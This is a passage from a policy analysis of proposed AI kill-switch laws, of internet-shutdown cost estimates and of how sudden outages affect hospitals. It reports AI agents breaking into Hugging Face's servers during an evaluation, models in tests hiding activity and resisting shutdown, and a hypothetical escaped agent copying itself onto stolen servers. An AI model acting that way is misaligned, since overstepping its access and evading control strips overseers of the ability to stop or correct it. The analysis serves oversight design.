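Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the break-in began in a test. The disclosure may have affected when the bill was introduced more than what it says. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement.

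The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Developers provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown so they can study the behavior, and they would probably run fewer tests if they had to tell the government every time a model did so. Government lawyers could still argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the break-in, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers weren't part of one. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that the agents were still working on their assigned evaluation, and that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

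The coverage rule is harder to get around because OpenAI had not released the model. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so OpenAI might not be a covered company for that model. Congress could fix this by covering models that a developer uses internally and excluding only what stays inside the test environment.

The trigger also requires that an incident has already happened. Under the harm test, the secretary would have to wait until ten people had died or the damage was done. This matters less for the other tests, because a system caught hiding its activity has already produced a covered incident, and the secretary could act before anyone got hurt. But the secretary could not act on a capability alone, such as a finding by evaluators that a model could probably copy itself to other computers but had not yet tried. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident after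 learning of it, which is a long time if the government has no other way to find out.

Orders go only to covered companies. These could include a cloud company that resells access to a frontier model, but not one that only rents out servers, carries traffic or supplies electricity. If the bill were law when the hospital in the Brown scenario called, the developer could receive an order but would be unable to carry it out. The mid-sized firm running the agent would almost certainly earn too little to be covered, and the bill would not apply to the data-center operator.

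### The FRONTIER Act

The Commerce secretary's power under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To use it, the secretary must find a foreseeable and material risk, present or impending, that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The bill gives no number for how likely the harm must be.

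Internal use counts, so the secretary could have issued an order about OpenAI's agents in July if the break-in had threatened harm on that scale.

In an emergency the secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. In that case the secretary must explain why in writing. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days of the request, and the secretary bears the burden of proof. A final order requires written facts and reasons, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.

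Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary has 14 days to answer a developer who asks for it to be lifted. Anthropic had no such protections in June and had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. Under the proposal, Commerce would also have had to show that Fable gave help with a cyber weapon and that this help was not publicly available. Anthropic could have disputed that with its finding that weaker public models could do the same.

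Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other orders on that ground would be unenforceable. This would stop officials from improvising with export controls, IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, at least when they acknowledge that motive. A future secretary could instead cite diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick reportedly did, and argue that the FRONTIER Act didn't apply. But the clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge could consider whether the secretary had motives other than the stated one.

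The same clause might do harm in a real emergency. If a developer refused to stop a system that was attacking the grid from the developer's data center, the Energy secretary might use section 215A to order the utility to disconnect the building. That order would restrict the developer's use of its model, largely because of the danger. While the attack continued, the utility's lawyers could reasonably wonder whether the FRONTIER Act had made the order unenforceable.

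An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, which might include an operator that keeps hosting a suspended model. By default it also covers modified versions. In the Brown scenario, the secretary could argue that the firm is a frontier developer, because the bill adds the computing power of the original training to that of any later modification. But the secretary's power extends only to a developer's own development, deployment and internal use. If a copy is running on stolen servers, nobody is deploying it, and the company that owns the servers is a victim rather than a partner, so the secretary could not send that company an order.

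The bill does more than its rival to get evidence to the person deciding. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. The 72 hours begin when the auditor makes that determination, which could be weeks after the first warning sign.

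The bill gives auditors mixed incentives. It protects them from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe, except in cases of willful misconduct, but not from lawsuits over losses from a false alarm. An auditor is therefore at less risk of a lawsuit if it wrongly keeps quiet than if it wrongly raises the alarm. A client that lost a month of sales to a false alarm might sue, though the auditor could answer that the law required the referral. The licensing rules, however, encourage auditors to report problems, since the department must revoke the license of an auditor whose approved models turn out to be unsafe, unless the auditor had flagged the problem and proposed an adequate fix.

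### Leaving the switch with the company

Kennedy's bill avoids political control by giving the government no kill switch. On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to the Turkish news site Anews. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy rejected the proposal, arguing that another study would only add delay. Both parties pushed back, according to The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’*. Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has a House bill on the same subject.

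Paul's example is a fair criticism of an open-ended mandate. The size thresholds in the Lieu and Obernolte bills would exempt most medical software. But a prescribing tool built on a frontier model would stop working when that model was shut down, whether or not the doctor had her own switch.

A company can shut down an AI system within minutes, on a suspicion that would never meet a statute's standard of evidence, but it loses money for every hour of a mistaken shutdown. Kennedy's approach therefore works best when the danger is obvious to the company, or when the company fears a lawsuit more than an outage.

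### Britain and California

The British amendment would create an explicit power to shut down an AI system or the data center running it. Neither American House bill names data centers. An order to shut down a data center works regardless of who owns the model, though a human-rights court would expect ministers to try disconnecting particular machines first. Ministers could already do much of this under the Civil Contingencies Act, once officials had written the regulations. A standing power would save the hours needed to write them, but it would lack the Act's automatic expiry and vote in Parliament unless the amendment copied them. Amendments from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

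In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The state's executive order of September 18, 2026, is weaker because a governor can direct state agencies but can't give them powers over private companies that the legislature has withheld.

Older state law may be more useful in an emergency. The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim an emergency over cyberterrorism, among other causes, and then commandeer private property, for which the state must pay reasonable value. A governor might take over a data center to switch it off, although lawyers would dispute whether an AI that no one is directing can commit terrorism. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't obviously prevent this, because its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials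 and its limits on state rules concern transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

### Political misuse

Officials could use a shutdown power to punish a company or extract concessions from it. Critics can point to the June directive and the promises Anthropic made to get it lifted. The Kill Switch Act would make such misuse easier because almost any developer has had a model that pursued an unintended goal, the secretary who issues an order also rules on the petition against it, and the order has no end date.

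The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards, but no court may review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one. The exception for constitutional claims covers only challenges to the section itself or to the secretary's authority, so a company claiming that a particular order was political revenge would have to wait. If the provisional order lapsed after 45 days and no final one followed, there might be no review at all. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode. Users might not learn the reasons either, because the secretary must send provisional orders to Congress within three days but has to publish only final ones.

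A judge might still hear a constitutional challenge to an order, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must make its intent clear before it can keep such claims out of court. It would be simpler for the bill to let a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the order stayed in force.

Supporters can reply that officials already have this power in a worse form, as the June directive showed, and would keep it if a new statute were defeated. This is a good argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would close most of the existing routes to that power, but a weak one for the Kill Switch Act, which would add a power without removing any.

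### Users and compensation

Hospitals, banks and software companies build on frontier models, and a stop order could affect them without warning. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary is to consider backup systems, earlier versions of a model and the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. An order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the secretary doesn't have to weigh its effects on users such as hospitals.

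The FRONTIER Act doesn't require that either, although it lets the secretary limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels, so hospitals could keep their access while everyone else lost theirs. But an order extends by default to customized versions and to later models trained substantially on the suspended model's output, so it could affect products whose users have never heard of the developer.

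A real emergency would hurt these customers too, as supporters might point out. Congress could reduce the harm from a false alarm by requiring critical users to have a tested fallback ready before anyone orders a shutdown.

Neither House bill would compensate developers or customers. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but this would probably not help them. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe, much longer than a 45-day suspension, was not automatically a taking.

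Congress might choose to pay anyway. The Department of Agriculture compensates poultry farmers for flocks it destroys to contain bird flu, partly so that they will report outbreaks early. A data-center operator that knew the government would cover its innocent tenants' losses would have less reason to wait for its lawyers before shutting down. Paying the developer of the dangerous system is harder to justify, because it would reward carelessness. The government could pay bystanders first and recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault. But an official who has to justify a very large payout may hesitate in a real emergency.

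### False reassurance

Perez argues that the kill-switch metaphor hides the difficulty of stopping an AI agent, and he begins with the failure to stop an escalator, a much simpler machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The hazard was visible, and any rider could have pressed the marked button beside them without permission.

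An AI company's staff would face a less visible hazard and have a commercial reason to delay a shutdown. If Congress only required a shutdown switch, voters might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had dealt with escaped AI systems.

A shutdown switch is not enough on its own, but that is a poor reason to oppose requiring one. In the incidents Perez counted, harmful agents went unstopped mostly because the technical means were missing, and the Kennedy and Lieu proposals would both require companies to supply those means. The history Perez gives also supports the proposals. In 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed, and waiting for a complete law of railway emergencies would not have made anyone better off.

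### Prospects in Congress

In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a possible floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before the new members arrived. On November 26 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

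The proposed laws would start in a friendlier Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Moran is co-chairing a new caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress, but it would have no power to issue orders.

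President Trump may be the larger obstacle. On September 14 he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes. By signing the FRONTIER Act, Trump would also give up the improvised powers his administration used in June.

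### Time-limited orders to infrastructure providers

Under all three congressional bills, an official who found an escaped copy of an AI in a rented data center would still have to go to court. Perez proposes short-term orders to infrastructure companies, which would fill that gap. He would also require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where that is possible, and he would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. He expects some stops to fail, so he wants fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

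In the Brown scenario, the official could order the data-center operator to disconnect the firm's machines for, say, 72 hours. The order could allow reconnection only after investigators have copied the disks, the firm has replaced every password the agent might have used, and someone outside the firm has checked the logs. If the hospital turned out to be wrong, the firm would lose three days' use of its machines, but other tenants would be unaffected. If investigators needed longer, the official would have to justify a renewal with what they had found. Someone outside her agency should probably approve the renewal, given how easily India's officials have renewed internet shutdowns.

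Finding the right machines to shut down would still be the hard part. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. Those guidelines might shorten the search, at least for agents whose owners follow them.

Restart conditions can be specific, as they are in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019, after two crashes. In November 2020 it listed what airlines had to do before each plane could carry passengers again, including installing new flight-control software, changing some wiring, testing a sensor and making a check flight. The agency could write that list because investigators had found the fault and every plane had a known owner.

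Investigators of an escaped AI could examine the machines they knew about, but they could never prove that no other copy existed. The conditions for lifting a shutdown order would therefore have to concern particular machines and passwords. If the order required proof that the agent was gone everywhere, the firm could never provide it, and the machines would stay off for as long as officials kept renewing the order.

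## What past internet shutdowns cost

An official who can't find the machines running an AI system may consider cutting off a whole region's internet. No government is known to have done that to stop an AI system, but governments have shut down the internet hundreds of times, usually because of protests, wars, elections or school exams. Several groups have estimated the damage, but their methods can give results that differ by a factor of several hundred for the same shutdown. Many of the people who publish these estimates also campaign against shutdowns or review tools for getting around them.

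### Methods based on GDP

The simplest method treats the internet as a slice of the economy that disappears when the network does. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, estimates the loss from a national shutdown like this:

loss = annual GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP × 2.54

The digital shares come from the Boston Consulting Group, which put India's at 5.6% and the United States' at 5.4%. The last number, 2.54, is one plus a multiplier of 1.54 for losses elsewhere in the economy. West describes this step loosely, but using 2.54 reproduces his published figures for a day without WhatsApp in Brazil and a week without the internet in the United States. For a regional shutdown, he also multiplies by the region's share of the population. For a blocked app, he replaces the digital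 share with 0.23% of GDP, an estimate of what free online services added to the American economy.

The multiplier is the weakest part. It comes from a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 other jobs, which describes how an economy grows over years. A café near a software company doesn't lose most of its customers on the afternoon the connection fails. The method also assumes the same loss for every day of a shutdown. West estimates that Morocco lost $320 million when it blocked internet calls for 182 days, which assumes that nobody found another way to make those calls in six months.

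Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook paid for, estimates the cost of a shutdown from the link between mobile data use and economic growth. An earlier study of 14 countries found that when mobile data use doubled, annual growth in GDP per person rose by half a percentage point on average. Deloitte assumes that losing all mobile data for a year would lower growth by the same amount, divides by 365 for a daily figure, and scales the result up to include fixed lines. It estimates that a day's shutdown costs $23.6 million per 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. Deloitte says these may be upper bounds for very short shutdowns, because the growth studies measured effects over much longer periods.

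Most of the cost figures in the news come from NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST), a free calculator from a group that monitors internet outages. It uses the Brookings formula for most of the world, and for sub-Saharan Africa a model that partly accounts for informal work. In 2021 NetBlocks added a 10% annual increase to the G20 countries' digital shares. If that compounds, India's 5.6% becomes 9% after five years, whether or not its digital economy grew that fast. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates".

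### The Internet Society's regression

Governments tend to shut down the internet when something else is already going wrong, so a simple comparison would blame the shutdown for the damage done by a riot. The Internet Society (2025), a nonprofit that promotes open internet access, tries to separate the two in its NetLoss calculator. It first predicts each country's shutdowns from elections, conflicts and whether the country had a shutdown in the past year. It then estimates how GDP, unemployment or foreign investment moves with the predicted shutdowns, allowing for inflation, urbanization and a few other factors. The result is a coefficient for the effect of one day, which goes into this formula:

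impact = coefficient × 100 × (annual GDP ÷ 365) × days × type share

The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same kind.

This method works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by causing new shutdowns, which is doubtful. An election can make investors wait, and an earlier shutdown may have driven some firms away for good. Conflict is used to predict shutdowns in the first step but isn't among the controls listed for the second, so the estimate could include some of a war's damage in the cost of a shutdown.

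The type share also has an odd effect. If a country blocks more apps in a given year, national and regional blackouts make up a smaller share of its shutdowns, which lowers the estimated cost of each blackout.

### One day without the internet in India

The Internet Society illustrates its formula with a hypothetical one-day, nationwide internet shutdown in India in 2021. It puts India's GDP that year at $10.2 trillion after adjusting for local prices, or $27.9 billion a day.

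| Method | Calculation | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| West | $27.9 billion × 5.6% × 2.54 | $4.0 billion |
| Deloitte | $0.6 million × 140 groups of 10 million people | $84 million |
| Internet Society | 0.0000085 × 100 × $27.9 billion × 35% | $8.3 million |

West's method gives a figure nearly 480 times the Internet Society's. The Internet Society made up the coefficient and the 35% type share in its illustration, so the live calculator would give a different figure, but it would have to be much higher to close the gap.

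Neither the highest nor the lowest estimate is believable. By West's method, India would lose a seventh of its output for the day, even though farms and building sites would keep working. By the Internet Society's, it would lose less than half a minute's worth of production. The Internet Society's figure may be so low partly because its calculator treats national and regional shutdowns as one category. India's shutdowns have mostly covered a district or a state, and a few days offline in one district hardly affect national GDP, so a coefficient estimated from such events is a poor guide to the effect of a national blackout. Deloitte's figure is perhaps the most reasonable of the three, though it depends on the assumption that losing the internet is the exact reverse of gaining it.

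### What the estimates leave out

People often postpone a purchase that they can't make today, so a one-day shutdown may cost less than estimates that count every missed transaction as a loss. Deloitte notes that postponing purchases gets harder as a shutdown continues. It cites a study of a 10-day internet outage at car-parts makers in the American Midwest. The study estimated the loss at about $65 million, with the damage growing toward the end.

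Most of the other omissions make the estimates too low. West leaves out lost tax revenue and the loss of confidence among investors and customers, who may stay away after the network returns. Informal work is hard to count anywhere. For example, a woman who sells clothes for cash through Instagram may not appear in GDP figures.

No method includes deaths. At the tool's launch, an Internet Society director said, "we can’t quantify the human cost of switching off the Internet", according to NetBlocks. A shutdown can cause serious harm even in a small area. In March 2015 Pakistan cut mobile service within five kilometers of a military parade near Islamabad, and West reports that the cutoff affected a major hospital and an airport.

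Few people have checked the models against recorded losses. In *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns*, an Internet Society post, Kreitem describes the COST figures it publishes as a best-effort assessment that one could later compare with companies' actual losses.

### Global totals

The most quoted annual total comes from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, which estimates that 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries cost $19.7 billion that year. Top10VPN reviews virtual private networks, the software people use to get around blocks, and it estimates costs with the NetBlocks tool. Its worldwide totals were $24.61 billion for 2022 and $7.69 billion for 2024.

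These swings come mostly from Russia, which accounted for $11.9 billion of the 2025 figure. Top10VPN attributes $3.73 billion of that to a single measure, under which Russian networks let only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites load, and calls this estimate a "high-level approximation." The total also leaves out social media blocks after their first year, on the assumption that users have moved to other platforms by then. That is sensible, but it means a block's estimated daily cost drops from the full rate on day 365 to zero on day 366.

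Access Now, a digital-rights group, counts shutdowns but doesn't estimate their cost. Its *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026) reports at least 313 in 52 countries, the most it has recorded. The 2024 count was 304 in 55 countries, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). Access Now's count is higher than Top10VPN's partly because Top10VPN includes only major shutdowns. For example, Top10VPN left out Jordan's exam-day blocks on messaging apps, which lasted no more than 90 minutes and used a few cell towers near exam centers. Access Now's count can't show severity, since a blocked app and a national blackout each count as one shutdown.

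### Egypt, 2011

Egypt's main internet providers went offline within about half an hour of each other early on January 28, 2011, during the protests that soon forced President Hosni Mubarak from office. Internet service returned on February 2. Mobile calls also stopped but resumed after a day, while text messages took longer. Landlines kept working, and some Egyptians used old modems to dial internet providers abroad. The undersea cables that cross Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia.

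One provider, Noor, stayed connected until January 31. Observers guessed that the government had spared it because its customers included the stock exchange and several large companies. The exemption protected very little because the exchange had suspended trading and banks had closed during the unrest, so there were few transactions to carry.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that the shutdown cost $90 million, or $18 million a day. It counted lost sales of telecommunications and internet services but left out tourism, call centers and online shops. West's formula, using the 4.9% digital share he gives for developing countries, would put the loss at about $375 million, about four times the OECD's estimate. The revolution was also hurting these businesses that week, so nobody can really check either figure.

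Telecom companies and firms with foreign customers bore much of the direct loss. In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two former officials 540 million Egyptian pounds, about $90 million, for damaging the economy. A higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

### Kashmir, 2019 to 2021

The Kashmir shutdown, which led to the Indian Supreme Court's 2020 ruling, lasted much longer and ended in stages. On the night of August 4, 2019, authorities cut mobile phones, landlines and the internet together. They restored landlines by early September and calls on monthly mobile contracts in mid-October. Slow mobile internet returned in January 2020, at first only for about 300 approved websites, and officials lifted that restriction in March. Fast mobile internet returned a year and a half after the cutoff.

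The Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which represents local businesses, estimated losses of about 179 billion rupees ($2.5 billion) and nearly 500,000 jobs in the Kashmir Valley over the first 120 days. West's method gives about $760 million for the same period, based on the valley's share of India's population. The chamber had an interest in a large number, but it was also estimating the cost of the whole crackdown, so much of the difference is probably real damage from causes other than the internet shutdown. The government had told tourists to leave, soldiers restricted movement, and many shopkeepers closed in protest.

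Software firms and craft exporters suffered directly because they couldn't reach clients elsewhere. By January 2020, people were taking a crowded train out of the valley to the town of Banihal, where they paid by the hour to go online and fill in job applications.

Most hospitals stayed open, and officials said they had worked normally throughout, but patients couldn't phone for an ambulance. In October 2019 The New York Times reported at least a dozen deaths among people who couldn't call one or reach a hospital in time. Doctors in small towns also lost a WhatsApp group they had relied on, in which cardiologists read heart tracings and advised on treatment. Keeping hospitals open, or even online, would not have replaced the ambulance calls or the group.

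### Iran, 2026

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on January 8, during nationwide protests, and was almost complete for 20 days, according to VOA's *Mobile internet tariffs in Iran rise by 40%* (2026). The second began on February 28, at the start of the US and Israeli military operation, and lasted about 88 days. Traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for much of that time and had recovered to 40% of its 2026 high by May 26, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026).

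Fox News' *Iran bleeds $1.56M every hour from internet blackout restrictions amid economic crisis* (2026) reports that Top10VPN's head of research used COST to estimate the January losses at $37.4 million a day and more than $780 million in all. For the second shutdown, Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) gives a NetBlocks estimate equal to $37.5 million a day. Motevalli's *Iranian businesses buckle under strain of record internet shutdown* reports that by May the outage had passed 70 days and the NetBlocks figure had passed $2.6 billion, which is again about $37 million a day. These totals are therefore a fixed daily rate multiplied by the number of days. At that rate the full 88 days would come to about $3.3 billion, but nobody measured the losses as they grew.

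Iranian estimates give some support to the daily rate. Iran's communications minister said in January that outages were costing the digital economy about 5 trillion rials a day and the wider economy nearly 50 trillion, or about $3 million and $31 million at May's open-market exchange rate. Iranian industry officials warned in April of losses of $30 million to $40 million a day. However, the officials may have known the NetBlocks figure when they gave theirs, which would make the agreement weaker evidence.

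War and the collapse of the currency were also damaging the economy. The owner of a Tehran clothing business told Motevalli that the job cuts came mainly from "the digital siege, not the bombs", and that his firm had lost 80% to 90% of its marketing channels. He sold through Instagram, so he would have noticed the shutdown more than a steelworker. But airstrikes also took his website down for several days by damaging the data center that hosted it.

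Small online sellers and freelancers seem to have lost the most. Iran's vice president for women's affairs said the shutdown hurt women disproportionately because they run most of the small businesses that depend on social media. A freelance web developer quoted in Iran International's *Iran halts petrochemical exports to supply domestic market* had no income left and was selling belongings to pay debts.

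### What the exemptions protected

Iran went furthest in keeping essential services running, because it had spent years building a domestic network that works without outside connections. In January, officials restored much of the domestic bandwidth, along with phone calls and text messages, but most people still couldn't reach foreign websites. Report's *Iran launches domestic satellite internet project to counter Starlink* (2026) quotes the head of Iran's National Virtual Space Center as saying that domestic banking, ride-hailing and messaging keep working when the country is cut off. He also admits that the domestic network has yet to reach its target level. His claim has no independent confirmation, and working payment systems don't help shops that can't reach their customers.

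Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedoms, describes a "two-tier" system in which a limited group of favored users keeps unrestricted access to the global internet.

In all three countries, exemptions worked better for institutions than for the people trying to reach them. A hospital's exempted connection doesn't help a patient whose phone has no service, and a whitelist of websites rarely includes every supplier's ordering system.

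An AI emergency adds a problem that these governments didn't have. In the Brown scenario, exempting hospitals and utilities from a regional shutdown would leave open connections that the agent already controls, but including them would cut off the services people need most. Officials would have to find out which hospitals the agent had entered before deciding whom to exempt, and that would be hard to do on the first night.

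### Scaling the figures to the United States and Europe

These shutdowns differ from an emergency AI shutdown in ways that affect the cost. Governments ordered them for political reasons, mainly to stop people from communicating with one another and the outside world. Most were partial, and they took place in economies that relied much less on cloud computing than the United States or Europe does now.

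Any estimate for a richer country therefore needs an explicit assumption, usually that a shutdown destroys a fixed share of each day's output. Deloitte's example of a highly connected country implies 1.9%. West's method implies about 15% for the United States, based on his 6% figure for the digital share and his estimate that a week offline would cost at least $54.1 billion. The American economy now produces roughly $82 billion a day, so a national internet shutdown would cost between $1.6 billion and $12.5 billion a day. The range for the European Union would be about two thirds of that.

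Both rates date from 2016, and firms have since moved much more of their work to the cloud, so the true cost could be above the range. It could also be below the range if the shutdown lasted only a few hours and people caught up the next day. The range excludes deaths and any equipment damage from a sudden stop.

West's regional formula counts the people living in the affected area, which doesn't work for a shutdown aimed at data centers. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centers but about 0.13% of the American population. The formula would put the cost of a day's shutdown there at no more than about $16 million, even though most of the people who depend on those data centers live elsewhere, some of them in other countries. Iran cut its links to the outside but kept its domestic servers running. American officials trying to stop an escaped model might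 have to switch off the servers themselves, so accidental failures at cloud companies are a better guide to the effects.

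## What sudden outages do to hospitals, power grids and payments

Accidental outages are an imperfect guide to how a stop order would affect bystanders. An official could warn the ambulance service before cutting anything off, whereas accidents happen without warning. But engineers start repairing an accidental outage within minutes, while officials would keep the machines off until they thought the danger had passed.

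### Hospitals

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The crashed machines couldn't receive a repair over the internet, so technicians had to go to each one, and some organizations were down for days.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours for signs of ransomware, which locks an organization's computers until it pays, when the CrowdStrike outage began. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), covers 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic's records software, from two weeks before the outage to two weeks after. At least one service stopped responding at 759 of these hospitals (34%). The researchers identified the purpose of 1,098 failed services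 and judged that 239 served patients directly, including fetal monitoring systems, viewers for medical scans and portals where staff read records. Of the failures that the address scans caught, 58% ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than two days.

Tully and colleagues' scans could detect servers that stopped responding, but not whether patients were harmed or whether nurses had found a way around the problem. More than half of the failed services had no clinical use or no identifiable one. The scans would also miss crashed computers that don't face the internet, such as one at a nurses' station. The study is good evidence of how many hospitals a single mistake can affect in a morning, but weak evidence of how badly it hurt anyone.

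Tully and colleagues also know of no American agency, company or trade group that can track hospital outages in near real time. An official who cut off a region would therefore have to rely mostly on phone calls, which might also be down, to learn which hospitals were in trouble.

Ransomware attacks give better evidence on deaths. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched attacks on US hospitals to bills from Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. They compared patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home in the five weeks before. Patients still in a hospital tend to be sicker than those who have left, so some difference in deaths is normal. To remove it, the researchers subtracted the difference they measured at hospitals with no attack.

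By this method, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised the death rate among Medicare patients already in the hospital by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. The average rate was about 3.7%, so the increase was more than a third, or 13 to 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Leaving out two large attacks that hit many hospitals at once barely changed the estimates but made them less certain.

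This number should be used with caution. An earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay put the increase at only 0.77 points under one comparison, and that result was on the edge of statistical significance. It also found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days, so some attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come soon anyway. The patients were mostly old, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a maternity ward.

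The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which infected more than 80 hospitals in England's National Health Service, had a milder effect. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the attack. It found no increase in emergency department deaths, although it considered deaths a crude measure of harm. Most infected hospitals were working normally again within about a week. McGlave and colleagues found larger effects on deaths in the attacks that forced hospitals to turn ambulances away or delay scheduled care, so severity probably explains part of the difference.

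An order to shut down an AI system would disrupt most hospitals much less than ransomware does, because it wouldn't lock their records. If officials shut down a cloud region where a hospital keeps its records, the disruption would be more like that of ransomware, because doctors would have to work without patients' histories, scans or drug orders.

### When the next hospital is down too

When attackers hit one hospital, patients go to another. McGlave and colleagues found that ambulance arrivals at the attacked hospital's emergency room fell by 26% in the first week, while total emergency visits in the wider area hardly changed. Neighboring hospitals had taken nearly all of the patients. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those neighboring hospitals.

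Smaller studies suggest that neighboring hospitals do struggle. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* covers two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month. Ambulance arrivals rose by about 35% from the month before, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, cite a study in which cardiac-arrest survival at hospitals near an attack fell from 40% to 4.5%. That study had only a few dozen patients, so the true drop could be much smaller. But cardiac-arrest patients need treatment within minutes, and an average over all inpatients would hide the harm to them.

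A regional cutoff would take nearby hospitals offline too, so patients could not be diverted to them. The ransomware estimates come almost entirely from places where patients could go elsewhere, so they are more likely to understate than overstate the deaths from a citywide cutoff lasting several days.

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 published studies of cyberattacks on health care, along with patients' and staff members' accounts from Reddit. They identify two groups at particular risk. People with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries can be harmed by a delay of minutes or hours. People who have cancer or diabetes, or who rely on a local pharmacy for regular prescriptions, depend on digital systems for treatment and can get worse quickly without it. The accounts also describe electronic door locks that kept staff from reaching a patient. These reports can't show how often these things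 happen, but they help identify what to check before ordering a cutoff.

Hospital care can also suffer when a supplier's systems go down. In 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, reportedly led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death, even though the attackers hadn't entered the hospitals' own systems. A stop order that exempted every hospital but not their laboratory's data center could cause the same kind of harm.

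### Emergency calls and payments

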